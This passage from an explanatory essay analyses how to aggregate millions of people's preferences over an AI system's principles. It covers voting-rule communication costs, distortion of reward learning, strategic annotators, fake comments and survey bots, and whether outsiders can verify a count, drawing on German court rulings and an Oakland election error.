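These answers contain about 27 bits. About 12 bits are enough if the principles lie on a single line, for example from most cautious to most permissive, and each person likes a principle less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. When someone's favourite drops out, their next choice must be one of its two remaining neighbours, so they only have to say which.

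De Panafieu and colleagues proved that, without such a restriction, no procedure for instant-runoff voting can do fundamentally better. They constructed a large set of profiles that all have the same winner, but for any two of them, taking some people's rankings from one and the rest from the other can change the winner. If people sent the same messages under two of these profiles, they would also send them under every such mixture, and the procedure would sometimes give the wrong winner. Each profile in the set therefore needs its own sequence of messages. With three alternatives and six people, the set has 180 profiles, so the six people must send at least eight bits between them.

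The number of bits a person sends understates the work they have to do. A favourite among 200 principles can be communicated in eight bits, but the person has to read all 200 first, which would take over half an hour at ten seconds each. The instant-runoff procedure also requires people to stay available for up to 198 rounds.

If an estimate is good enough, the developer can instead ask each person to compare one random pair. Ten million people would then provide about 500 answers per pair, enough to estimate most majorities to within about four percentage points. Each principle would appear in about 100,000 comparisons, enough to estimate all 200 Borda scores to within about 0.7 points with 99 per cent probability. This would take about 14,000 hours of people's time instead of 17 million.

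### Identical votes with different welfare

Even an unlimited number of these comparisons may not reveal which outcome would benefit people most. Suppose people compare a reply that protects privacy with a friendlier one. Each person gets a benefit, or utility u, between 0 and 1 from each reply. Their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, but with each person's own utility in place of a shared reward. A person picks reply A over reply B with probability σ(β(u(A) − u(B))), where β measures how reliably choices follow utility.

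With β = 5, someone who values one reply at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one 99.3 per cent of the time. Someone who values the better one at only 0.1 picks it 62 per cent of the time. Now consider two populations of ten million:

| | 2 million people | 8 million people | Share choosing privacy | Total utility of privacy | Total utility of friendliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | privacy 1, friendliness 0 | privacy 0, friendliness 0.1 | 50% | 2 million | 0.8 million |
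| Population 2 | privacy 0, friendliness 1 | privacy 0.1, friendliness 0 | 50% | 0.8 million | 2 million |

(A value of 0.1007 instead of 0.1 would make the split exactly even.) The developer sees the same even split in both cases, so it cannot tell which population it has. Yet privacy provides 2.5 times as much utility as friendliness in Population 1, and the reverse is true in Population 2.

The comparisons fail because a preference ten times as strong moves a person's choices only four times as far from an even split, by 49 percentage points instead of 12. Halpern and colleagues note that this kind of ambiguity arises unless the probability of choosing a reply rises linearly with the difference in utility. If people always pick the reply they prefer, their choices don't show how strongly they prefer it.

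This is a defect only if the developer wants strength of preference to count. An election gives mild and strong preferences the same weight, and many people regard that as fair. Adding up utilities also assumes that one person's 0.5 means the same as another's. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) argues for measuring strength as a way around majority cycles and Arrow's theorem, which states that no voting procedure based only on rankings satisfies certain basic conditions of efficiency and fairness. If utilities are comparable, the developer can choose the reply with the highest average utility.

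### How much welfare a rule can lose

Distortion, which earlier compared a panel's choice with the best one, can also measure how much utility a rule loses through missing information. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define the distortion of a rule as

the worst case, over all populations, of (highest average utility of any reply) ÷ (average utility of the reply the rule selects)

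when the number of comparisons is unlimited. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people might get only half the utility they could have had.

If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible replies, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

D(β) = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

The proof extends the example of privacy and friendliness. A small minority gets a utility of 1 from one special reply and nothing from the rest. Everyone else gets a tiny utility from every reply except the special one. With the right group sizes, every pair of replies splits the population evenly, so the developer can only guess which reply is special. If there are many replies, the guess will almost certainly be wrong.

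Standard reward learning, which amounts to the Borda count, can do worse than this minimum. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most D(β)², and that for large β it is at least about β, which is twice the minimum. Maximal lotteries, which choose a reply at random with calculated probabilities, achieve the minimum, D(β), exactly.

| β | Chance of choosing a reply worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee | Upper limit for standard reward learning |
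|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The potential loss grows as people's choices become more consistent, because in this model only occasional choices of the worse reply show that a preference is weak. Less consistent choices reveal more about how strong a preference is, but the developer needs more of them to average out the noise.

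The guarantee for maximal lotteries follows from a bound on the Bradley–Terry curve:

probability of choosing A over B − 1/2 ≤ β × (u(A)/4 − ℓ × u(B)), where ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β

The right-hand side is linear in the utilities, so the bound also holds for averages over the population. People choose a reply drawn from a maximal lottery at least half the time against any fixed reply, including the one with the highest average utility. The left-hand side is then at least zero, so the best reply's average utility is at most D(β) = 1/(4ℓ) times the lottery's.

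Developers also usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. Under this limit, the distortion of standard reward learning can grow exponentially with β. Nash learning from human feedback, a training method that applies the idea of maximal lotteries to a model's replies, keeps the guarantee of D(β).

Actual losses may be much smaller than these worst cases. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) took people's ratings of four coffees and simulated one comparison per person. They then used held-back ratings to measure the utility each method provided. With Nash learning, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.28. Their method, which can recommend different coffees to different groups, reduced it to 1.08. Preferences about coffee may be a poor guide to preferences about moral principles,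 but the experiment shows that distortion isn't always large.

Serving groups differently helps when each group's members want similar things. If half the population wants only privacy and half wants only friendliness, one reply for everyone satisfies half of them, while two replies can satisfy them all. This does not help a developer who needs a single set of principles. Brodkey and colleagues also prove that the developer cannot improve the worst case by choosing each question based on earlier people's answers.

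### A second answer from the same person

Stronger assumptions about people's preferences make the problem easier. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) model each person's utility as a weighted sum of a reply's features, such as privacy and brevity. They also assume that the squares of each person's weights add up to 1 and that the developer can ask about any combination of features. One comparison per person is then enough to find the reply with the highest average utility.

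The developer asks each person whether they prefer more or less of a random combination of features. Averaging the combinations that people want more of gives a list of numbers proportional to the population's average weights. This avoids the lower bound on distortion because, under these assumptions, someone who cares little about privacy must care more about something else, and questions about other features can reveal what that is.

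One comparison per person still cannot show how divided people are. Suppose half of one population wants as much privacy as possible and the other half wants as little as possible. A second population divides in the same way over brevity. The developer asks whether people would like replies to be more private and briefer, and whether they would like them to be more private but longer. In the first population, half the people say yes to both and half say no to both. In the second, everyone says yes to exactly one. Each question on its own splits both populations evenly, so the developer can tell them apart only by asking the same person both questions.

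Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of weights in the population. One comparison is enough if people also say whether their preference is strong, for almost any fixed definition of "strong". To use two comparisons per person, the developer has to record which answers came from the same person, and alignment datasets often omit this. The number of people required also grows with the number of features, and language models represent text with thousands of them.

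A developer who knows the distribution of people's utilities can pursue goals other than the highest average. Halpern and colleagues compare a reply that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but a developer who maximises the product of people's utilities would choose the first. Asking people more detailed questions cannot settle which goal is right. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that collecting preferences person by person leaves open how to combine them.

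Without assumptions like a weighted sum of features, extra comparisons may help only if the developer is willing to overrule majorities. Gölz and colleagues consider rules, including Borda and maximal lotteries, under which an alternative that loses every majority contest is no more likely to win than it would be in a uniformly random draw. D(β) is still the lowest distortion any such rule can guarantee, however many comparisons each person makes. In Population 1, for example, friendliness might win by a few votes while privacy provided about 2.5 times as much utility. To get that extra utility, the rule would have to choose privacy against the majority.

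### How long people take to choose

Response times can reveal how strong a person's preference is without extra questions. Echenique and colleagues use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until the balance reaches a threshold in favor of one. A strong preference moves the balance faster, so it usually leads to a quicker choice. The choices alone, without the times, follow the Bradley–Terry model.

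In the example with β = 5, suppose one unit of time in the model is a second. People with a utility difference of 1 take 2.5 seconds on average, and people with a difference of 0.1 take 6.1 seconds. In Population 1, those who choose privacy therefore take an average of 4.7 seconds and those who choose friendliness take 6.1. In Population 2 the averages are reversed, so the developer can tell the populations apart.

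Echenique and colleagues prove that weighting choices suitably by response time recovers the average utility difference, even if everyone is anonymous and chooses only once. With enough people, distortion falls to 1. They tested the method on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They compared its estimate of the group's average priorities with the average of separate estimates for each person. On a scale where 1 means the two estimates point in the same direction, they scored 0.998 with response times and 0.993 to 0.994 without them.

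The improvement is small because the choices alone already gave a good estimate. The theory also assumes that everyone has the same threshold, whereas some people are more cautious than others. When people compare two long replies, they spend much of the time reading, so a slow reader with strong views could look like someone who hardly cares.

### Answers that change

These methods assume that each person has fixed utilities and treat a changed answer as random noise. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeatedly asked the same people the same questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Over two weeks, people changed some of their answers, and did so more often when they found the decision difficult.

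Independent changes in people's answers do little harm in a large vote. If 60 per cent of people prefer truthfulness to privacy and each person has a 10 per cent chance of giving the opposite answer, truthfulness still wins by about 58 to 42. But many people may change their answers in the same direction, for example after news of a data leak. A vote of ten million would then measure that week's opinion precisely, but it would not show what the same people would say a month later.

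Asking each person twice does not reveal why an answer changed. With β = 5, someone with a steady preference of 0.1 would give two different answers 47 per cent of the time, and someone with no settled view, who answers at random, would do so 50 per cent of the time. The second person has no underlying utility for an algorithm to recover. The developer could ask again after people have read arguments on both sides, but would then have to decide whether to count their first answer or their later one.

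## Strategic answers and fake participants

People with settled views may still misreport them, and under almost every voting rule they sometimes benefit from doing so. In a vote of ten million, one person can rarely gain this way, but a coordinated group may. Fake accounts are the larger threat to an open online vote, because an attacker can add them far more easily than persuade real people.

### Why an honest ranking can backfire

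Suppose three people rank four principles, and the developer uses the Borda rule:

| | First (3 points) | Second (2 points) | Third (1 point) | Last (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | truthfulness | privacy | friendliness | brevity |
| Ben | truthfulness | privacy | brevity | friendliness |
| Cal | privacy | friendliness | brevity | truthfulness |

Privacy wins with 7 points to truthfulness's 6. If Ann moves privacy to last place, it drops to 5 points and truthfulness wins, which is what she wanted.

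This problem extends beyond Borda. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that any rule that picks a single winner from people's rankings without using chance either always gives one fixed person their favourite among the possible winners or sometimes lets someone gain by misreporting. The theorem assumes that people may hold any ranking and that at least three alternatives can win.

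According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, a strategyproof rule must in effect offer each person a menu of outcomes that depends only on other people's answers, then give them their favourite from it. Borda fails this test because Ann can make truthfulness win only by misreporting her ranking.

Misreporting can also leave everyone worse off. Suppose half of ten million people rank truthfulness first and privacy second, the other half do the reverse, and everyone ranks friendliness third out of 200 principles. With honest rankings, truthfulness and privacy average 198.5 points each and friendliness gets 197. If everyone instead ranks their second choice last, truthfulness and privacy average 99.5 points each. Friendliness moves up to second place on every ballot and wins with 198, although everyone prefers both truthfulness and privacy to it.

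### Strategic annotators

Standard reward learning approximates the Borda count, so annotators, like Borda voters, face a temptation to misreport their preferences. For example, an annotator who wants truthful replies to win may be shown a reply that protects privacy and a brief one. Even if they prefer the reply that protects privacy, picking the brief one may help truthfulness win if privacy is its main rival.

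*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines two recent training methods for annotators who disagree. One maximises a cautious estimate of everyone's total utility, and the other maximises the utility of the worst-off annotator. Neither is strategyproof, so an annotator can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose one annotator cares only about privacy and another only about friendliness. Reply A scores 0.5 on both features, while reply B scores 0.75 on privacy and 0 on friendliness. The first method chooses A because its total utility is 1, compared with 0.75 for B. If the first annotator pretends to dislike friendliness as much as they like privacy, A's apparent total falls to 0.5. The method then chooses B, and that annotator gets 0.75 instead of 0.5.

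In the worst case, one strategic annotator can destroy almost all the benefit of training. Suppose everyone else mildly prefers reply A, but the strategic annotator gets a tiny benefit from reply B. Reply B also rhymes, which nobody cares about. By claiming to care about rhyme as strongly as the method allows, the annotator can get B chosen.

This example works for any number of annotators only because the others' preferences get weaker as their number grows, so their combined strength never exceeds the maximum that one person can claim. With ten million annotators, each of the others would have a preference only a ten-millionth as strong as that maximum. If each preference were even 1 per cent as strong as the maximum, one person could outweigh no more than a couple of hundred others.

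### The price of strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof training method for *n* annotators achieves at most 1/*n* of the highest possible total utility, however many comparisons it uses. They turn elections into training problems, so that a strategyproof training method would also give a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to rules that use chance, such a rule can only follow one person, choose between two replies fixed in advance, or pick at random among rules of these two kinds.

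Suppose each of ten people has a different favourite reply, worth 1 to them, and all ten have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. Other replies are worth nothing. Choosing one person's favourite gives a total utility of 1, while choosing the shared second choice would give 9.9. If there are many possible replies, a pair of replies fixed in advance will probably not include that second choice.

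The bound is severe because it allows any combination of preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features and adds up across the questions the model answers. The developer can then settle each question with a separate vote between two replies. Nobody gains by misreporting, because a false vote can only help the reply they like less and has no effect on other questions.

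For the 200 principles, the developer could similarly hold 200 yes-or-no votes, if how much a person values one principle doesn't depend on which others pass. But these votes would not rank the principles. Separate votes on all 19,900 pairs can produce cycles, and resolving a cycle makes the result for one pair depend on votes about others, which again gives people a reason to misreport their preferences.

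Wojtowicz and colleagues find that even standard reward learning is strategyproof under narrow conditions. People must always choose the reply they prefer, and the training questions must match those the model later answers. The model must also choose between replies with the probabilities that the fitted rewards predict. Choosing this way has, on average, the same effect as asking a random annotator each question. If a developer instead trains the model to give only the highest-scoring reply, the result is closer to a Borda winner, and Ann's trick can work again.

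Following random annotators can lead to large losses if a majority mildly prefers something that seriously harms a minority, and in the worst case the loss has no limit. The loss was limited in four sets of real preferences, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and AI replies, because they contained no such conflicts. Neither paper measures how often annotators misreport, so it is unclear how much a developer would gain by accepting this loss.

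### A method based on medians

The theorem also allows strategyproof rules when people's preferences have a simple structure. Suppose three people vote on how cautious an AI system should be, from 0 to 10, and want 2, 5 and 8. Each prefers a result closer to their own number. If the developer takes the average, the person who wants 8 can raise the result from 5 to about 5.7 by reporting 10. If the developer takes the median, any report of 5 or more from that person leaves the result at 5, and a lower report moves it further from 8.

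Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this idea to training. Their method estimates how much weight each annotator gives to every feature, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the model that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins. With *n* annotators, *q* comparisons from each and *d* features, the guarantees are roughly as follows, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

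most that anyone can gain by misreporting = κ × √(d/q)

most average utility lost = √(d/n) + κ* × n × √(d/q)

Here κ is large if someone's comparisons reveal little about the replies that at least one possible model would give, and κ* is the same measure for the best model. People therefore gain little by misreporting if everyone makes many well-chosen comparisons.

The method assumes that the developer can adjust each feature without affecting the others, so that protecting privacy never makes a reply less helpful. The second guarantee also requires the median weight to be close to the average. Suppose 60 per cent of people give brevity a weight of −0.1 and the other 40 per cent give it +1. The median is −0.1 but the average is +0.34, so the method makes replies longer even though shorter ones would provide more utility. Adding more people with the same split of opinion does not correct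 this.

The last term is also a problem because it grows with the number of people. With ten million annotators and κ* around 1, keeping this term below 1 takes about 10^14 comparisons per person for every feature. The factor *n* comes from the way the proof bounds the error in a median, so actual losses may be far smaller, but the guarantee is useless for a vote of this size.

### How large a group has to be

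One person among ten million has little reason to misreport. If everyone chose between two principles by tossing a coin, a single vote would have about a one in 4,000 chance of deciding the result. If support is split 51 to 49, the chance is practically zero.

A coordinated group has much more influence on a close vote than on one with a clear leader. In the coin-toss example, the typical lead is about the square root of the number of voters, or 3,200 votes. If another 3,200 people all vote for truthfulness, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 84 per cent, and with 6,400 people it rises to 98 per cent. But if privacy leads by 51 to 49, a group needs more than 200,000 extra votes to overturn the result, and this number grows in proportion to the population.

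Under Borda, a group can greatly increase its power by misreporting its rankings. Someone who honestly ranks truthfulness first and privacy second gives truthfulness a one-point advantage, but can raise it to 199 points by moving privacy to last place among 200 principles. If privacy leads by an average of half a place, the gap estimated earlier for principles with evenly spread support, its lead among ten million people is five million points. About 25,300 people could overturn that lead by misreporting in this way, and an organisation with enough members could coordinate them with one email.

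Computational hardness does not reliably protect elections from manipulation, although some researchers have hoped it would. It is NP-hard to decide whether two people can make a chosen alternative win under Borda, but this again concerns the worst case, and manipulators do not need an exact answer. If they know how everyone else will vote, a simple greedy method finds a plan that needs at most one person more than the smallest group that could succeed, which makes no difference to a group of 25,300.

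### Forged comments

Strategyproof rules assume that each person answers once. If the developer uses the answer of a randomly chosen participant, someone with 1,000 accounts is 1,000 times as likely to be chosen as someone with one. Enough fake accounts can also move a median or win a yes-or-no vote.

The US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments in 2017 on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. The New York attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel 2021, *New York Attorney General*). One 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million in favour of net neutrality. A broadband industry group spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million fake comments supporting repeal. The firms it hired attached names and addresses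 they had already collected, and one used details from a data breach. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew about the fraud.

The penalties came years after the repeal. Three of the firms responsible for fake comments agreed to pay $4.4 million in 2021, and three more agreed to pay $615,000 in 2023 (Insurance Journal, 2023).

The industry campaign cost about 50 cents per fake comment. At that price, an attacker could overturn a 60–40 result among ten million people for about $1 million, or a lead of 3,200 votes for about $1,600.

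Language models make it easier to write a different message for every name. In June 2025, Southern California's air quality agency rejected a plan to discourage gas heaters after receiving more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, an advocacy platform that uses AI. The agency's board normally receives no more than a handful of comments on any item. Agency insiders thought the opposing comments had almost certainly influenced the decision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026).

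It is uncertain how many of these comments were forged. ZDNet Korea's *AI로 정부 정책에 영향력 행사...美 대기질 규제안 부결* reports that the board voted seven to five against the plan. It also reports that five people answered when the agency checked whether they had written the comments. Two said yes and three knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of forged comments could be from about 15 to 95 per cent. CiviClick's chief executive says the company contacted more than 500,000 residents and sent messages only for those who agreed.

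A person who agrees to send an AI-written message is still a real participant. Software that detects AI-written text would therefore reject some genuine opinions and accept forged comments written by humans.

Other agencies have had similar trouble. *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, reports that ten residents denied sending messages that carried their names in a campaign against San Francisco Bay Area clean air rules. New Mexico's environment department changed its comment portal in August 2026 after reports of fraudulent support for a data centre's air quality permits, according to KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026).

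### AI systems that answer surveys

An AI system can also pose as a survey participant. Sean Westwood built one that answers surveys on its own and concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response comes from a human. DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025) reproduces his abstract. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that Westwood's paper and two later ones overstate the danger and confuse several different risks.

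Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study that found they are not yet doing so. Employees of Prolific, which recruits people for online studies and so has an interest in the answer, helped write both this study and the reply to Westwood. An outside researcher called the study rigorous but said that coordinated fraud by humans, some of whom use language models, is part of a broader problem.

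Westwood's experiment and the later study may both be right, since the first shows what is possible and the second concerns how often it happens. But someone who cheats in a paid survey usually earns only a small fee, while influencing the principles of a widely used AI system could be worth far more. Developers therefore can't reliably use a low rate of AI responses in surveys to predict the rate in a vote on those principles.

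### What the defences cost

Forgers can use real people's names and addresses, so the developer has to confirm that each participant controls the identity they give, for example through a government login or a code sent by post. This may link people's opinions to their names, which could discourage honest answers. An identity service can reduce this problem by giving each person one anonymous digital token, so that the developer learns only that a new person is voting. People could still sell their tokens or let an AI system vote for them.

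Identity checks also exclude people without the right documents. Suppose a tenth of a population lack documents, and 70 per cent of them prefer privacy to truthfulness. If 50.5 per cent of the whole population prefer privacy, only 48.3 per cent of those with documents do, so the check changes the winner from privacy to truthfulness even if there are no fake accounts.

A less intrusive check is to contact a random sample of participants and ask whether they took part. Replies from about 400 people would let the developer estimate the share of forged submissions to within five percentage points. The developer has to find the contact details independently, because a forger who supplied an email address can also answer messages sent to it. The check cannot identify forged submissions outside the sample, so the developer may have to repeat the vote.

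The developer can keep out uninvited accounts by asking only a random sample of people from a reliable register. This leaves most people without a say, and an attacker needs to influence fewer people to change the result. If truthfulness beats privacy by 55 to 45, an attacker has to change about 500,000 votes out of ten million, but only about 950 in a sample of 19,100. The developer therefore needs to keep the names of the sample secret. Even invited people may let a chatbot answer for them.

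Another defence is bridging-based scoring, which favours statements that opposing groups both support. Anthropic's 2023 exercise multiplied the share of one opinion group that supported a statement by the share of the other that did. Suppose each group has five million people, and 90 per cent of the first but 20 per cent of the second support a statement. Its overall support is 55 per cent, and its bridging score is 0.18. If five million fake accounts join the first group and support the statement, overall support rises to 70 per cent but the bridging score rises only to 0.19.

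An attacker can get around this by making the fake accounts vote like the second group on everything else. Support in that group then rises to 60 per cent, and the score rises to 0.54. If the fake accounts instead form their own opinion group, they can block any statement by rejecting it, because multiplying by their near-zero support brings the score close to zero.

Bridging also limits which principles can pass. Under the 2023 exercise's cut-off of about 0.72, a principle needs at least 72 per cent support in both groups, so one group can block a protection that matters mainly to the other.

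## Choosing a rule whose count others can repeat

Outsiders need only a table of 39,800 numbers to repeat a Kemeny count of 200 principles, but they may need all ten million ballots to repeat an instant-runoff count. This is true even though instant-runoff voting is easy to compute and Kemeny is NP-hard. A developer who wants people to be able to check the result therefore has to consider how much data they would need, as well as computing time.

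### The argument for simple rules

The argument for simple rules has three premises:

- People who lose a vote must be able to satisfy themselves that they really lost.
- They can do so only if someone other than the organiser can repeat the count.
- Complicated rules put a repeat count out of reach.

If all three are true, a developer should use a simple rule even when a more complicated one would represent people's views better.

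People whose preferred principles lose have the most reason to suspect the count. If the developer adopts 75 principles, someone whose favourite came 76th has to live with an AI system that ignores it. They are unlikely to accept the developer's word that the count was correct, since the developer may profit from the result.

Chevaleyre, Lang and colleagues, in *Compiling the votes of a subelectorate*, explain how a rule could prevent others from repeating the count. Suppose each district counts its own ballots and, under plurality or Borda, publishes one total per candidate. Parties can send people to watch the local count, and any voter can add up the published totals. Under another rule, a district might have to publish how many voters gave each possible ranking. That list could be too long to publish, and voters might then be reluctant to accept the rule. Some complicated rules avoid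 this problem because they need only short local results.

### Two German judgments

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and without special expert knowledge. The case concerned voting machines that about two million people used in the 2005 parliamentary election. The machines stored votes only electronically, so voters could not tell whether a machine had recorded their choice correctly, and a recount would only have read the same memory again.

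The court found that officials' test of a sample machine did not let citizens check the election itself, and that publishing the test reports or the source code would not have been enough because only specialists could evaluate them. It saw no constitutional need for a fast result, and noted that Germany usually has a preliminary one within hours without machines. It was particularly concerned that an error in one program could affect every machine, whereas falsifying paper ballots on a large scale takes great effort and risks discovery.

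The court would still allow a computer that also prints a paper record for the voter to check, or a scanner that reads paper ballots, because people can recount the paper. It left the 2005 result in place.

In November 2023 the German Federal Constitutional Court considered whether voters must be able to understand the electoral law. When a German party wins more constituency seats than its share of the party vote would give it, other parties receive extra seats to compensate. A 2020 law changed this calculation, and 216 members of parliament challenged it, partly for being unclear. One expert who gave evidence doubted whether even experts could still understand electoral law, according to *Third Party Expert at the German Federal Constitutional Court on Electoral Law*.

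The court upheld the law by five votes to three. Its press release, *The 2020 Federal Elections Act is constitutional* (2023), concedes that voters will probably not understand the details from the text alone. The majority found this acceptable because the provisions are addressed mainly to the bodies that run elections. Voters can use other sources, including the Federal Returning Officer's published model calculations. The dissenting judges thought that voters must be able to understand the seat calculation from the law itself, because people can vote freely only if they can foresee how their vote may affect the make-up of parliament.

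The two judgments are compatible because checking a count is different from predicting its result. The seat calculation starts from public vote totals, so a voter who doubts it can ask a newspaper or a university to repeat it. Nobody could repeat the count inside the 2005 machines. Neither judgment binds an AI developer, but together they suggest a possible standard that allows a complicated rule as long as others can check the count.

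### Adding up local tallies

A rule is precinct summable if anyone can find the winner by adding short tallies that each polling place publishes. Bristow-Johnson (2023) adds in *Precinct Summability*, a document submitted to Vermont's legislature, that a rule fails this test if the tallies are too numerous to publish at the polling place. In an online vote, the developer could instead publish tallies for each country or each group of 1,000 people.

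Electowiki's *Summability criterion*, a page on a wiki about voting methods, gives a mathematical version. With *m* alternatives and *n* people, a rule is summable of order *k* if the tally never needs more than

c × m^k × log n bits

for some constant *c*, and if adding the tallies in any order gives the same total. Plurality, approval and Borda are first-order summable, because each polling place needs to publish only one total per alternative. Schulze, ranked pairs and Kemeny are second-order summable, because they need the pairwise matrix. Instant-runoff voting is not summable of any order.

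The table shows how many numbers each polling place would have to publish.

| Alternatives | Approval or Borda | Pairwise rules | Instant-runoff, one number per possible ballot | Instant-runoff, one number per candidate and set of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 15 | 12 |
| 6 | 6 | 30 | 1,956 | 192 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 9,864,100 | 5,120 |
| 200 | 200 | 39,800 | 2 × 10^375 | 1.6 × 10^62 |

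In the fourth column, people may rank as many or as few candidates as they like. A ballot that leaves only the last place blank means the same as a complete one, so Bristow-Johnson counts the two as one, which reduces the figure for ten candidates to about 6.2 million.

The last column comes from a smaller tally in *Voting Compilation Revisited* (Chevaleyre, Lang and Maudet, 2026). For each candidate and each set of rivals, the polling place reports how many people rank the candidate above all of those rivals. That number is the candidate's vote when only those rivals remain in the race. With ten candidates, each has 2^9 possible sets of rivals, which makes 5,120 numbers. This is far below 9.9 million, but each additional candidate more than doubles it.

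A pairwise tally must record the number of people on each side, even for a rule like Copeland that looks only at which side wins. For example, truthfulness might beat privacy in a district of three voters, while both voters in a second district prefer privacy. If the first district split two to one, privacy wins overall by three votes to two, but if it was unanimous, truthfulness wins by the same score. Chevaleyre and colleagues prove in their earlier paper that a district's summary must hold at least as much information as the pairwise matrix, the table of these counts, for any rule that uses only this matrix and always elects an alternative that beats every other when one exists. If two districts' matrices differ by even one vote on one pair, some set of votes elsewhere would make that difference decide the winner.

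### Easy to compute and easy to check

The difficulty of computing a result and the length of the tallies are separate properties, and all four combinations exist:

| | Short tallies are enough | Outsiders need the ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to compute | Approval, Borda, Schulze | Instant-runoff voting |
| NP-hard | Kemeny | Proportional approval voting with many places to fill |

Suppose the developer divides the ten million people into 10,000 groups and publishes a pairwise matrix for each. Any outsider with a laptop can confirm the overall matrix within seconds by adding the 398 million numbers. Under instant-runoff voting, they need far more data, but can then finish the count in at most 199 rounds of simple arithmetic.

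To check a Kemeny result, an outsider has to add up the matrices and then confirm that no other ranking has fewer disagreements. A good solver may confirm this within seconds. If it doesn't finish and nobody finds a better ranking, the outsider can neither confirm the result nor refute it.

A Kemeny count would probably fail the German court's 2009 test, since few citizens could judge whether a solver had worked correctly. Schulze's rule uses the same matrix but needs no search. A developer who wants the public to be able to check the count therefore has a reason to prefer Schulze, even where Kemeny is fast enough.

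Summability also doesn't ensure that people can check the local tallies by hand. At one second per pair, observers would need about 5,500 hours to count the 19,900 pairs in each of 1,000 complete rankings. Under approval voting, they would count 200 yes-or-no answers per person and could finish in about 56 hours. Only the approval count is realistic without a computer, and even that would take a team several days.

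### Publishing every ballot

Places that use instant-runoff voting usually count the ballots centrally. RCTab, a program that counts ranked ballots, needs the full set of ballots or cast vote records, according to its documentation, *Tabulation Options for RCV Tabulation*. A cast vote record is the voting system's electronic record of the choices on one ballot. If officials publish these records, anyone can repeat the count.

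Officials can also leave the ballots at the polling places and count in rounds. Each polling place reports its first-choice totals, the central office announces which candidate is eliminated, and the polling places report again. With ten candidates, each polling place reports at most 54 numbers, compared with 90 for a pairwise matrix, although Electowiki describes counting in rounds as requiring more data. Every polling place must also keep its ballots ready until the last round, which is a greater inconvenience than reporting the numbers. If ballots found later change an early elimination, officials must redo the rounds that followed it.

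An outsider who has every ballot can repeat the count under any rule that is feasible to compute, so publishing complete records greatly weakens the claim that complicated rules prevent repeat counts. The amount of data is no longer a serious obstacle. Ten million rankings of 200 principles would fit in about two gigabytes, which is smaller than many film files.

The greater problem is privacy. Wikipedia's *Ranked voting* describes an election in which more than 16,000 ranking patterns each appeared on only one ballot. With 200 principles, almost every complete ranking would be unique. Someone who knew a friend's first few choices could look up the rest. A vote buyer could assign each seller one of the 3.6 million possible orders for the last ten principles, then check the published records before paying. A pairwise matrix for 1,000 people makes both the lookup and the check much harder.

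Repeating a count also can't show whether the records match what people actually chose. Audits of paper ballots address that question.

### The wrong winner in Oakland

A school board election in Oakland, California, shows how outsiders can use cast vote records to correct a result. The city used instant-runoff voting in November 2022 to fill the District 4 seat. According to Oakland North (2023), Alameda County certified Nick Resnick as the winner on 8 December. Mike Hutchinson had come third.

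A writer from FairVote, a group that supports ranked choice voting, explained what went wrong on Election Law Blog. Some voters had left the first-choice column blank or written in an ineligible candidate. Under the city's rules, their ballots should have counted immediately for their second choice, but a wrong setting made the software leave them out of the first round. Hutchinson was 29 votes behind Pecolia Manigo, so the software eliminated him before adding the missing ballots back. Resnick narrowly beat Manigo in the final round.

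FairVote's researchers repeated the count using cast vote records from the county. The missing ballots added 80 votes for Hutchinson and 14 for Manigo, which put Hutchinson 37 votes ahead of Manigo. She was then eliminated instead, and enough of her supporters preferred Hutchinson for him to beat Resnick.

The county registrar learned of a possible problem on a Friday and told the candidates the following Wednesday, 28 December, according to ABC7 News. No other result changed. Ballotpedia's *Tallying error in Oakland, Calif., led to inaccurate election results* (2023) reports that Resnick's lawyer questioned whether the registrar had authority to recount a certified election. Resnick took office on 9 January. A judge declared Hutchinson the winner on 6 March, according to Ballotpedia's *Oakland Unified School District, California, elections (2022)*.

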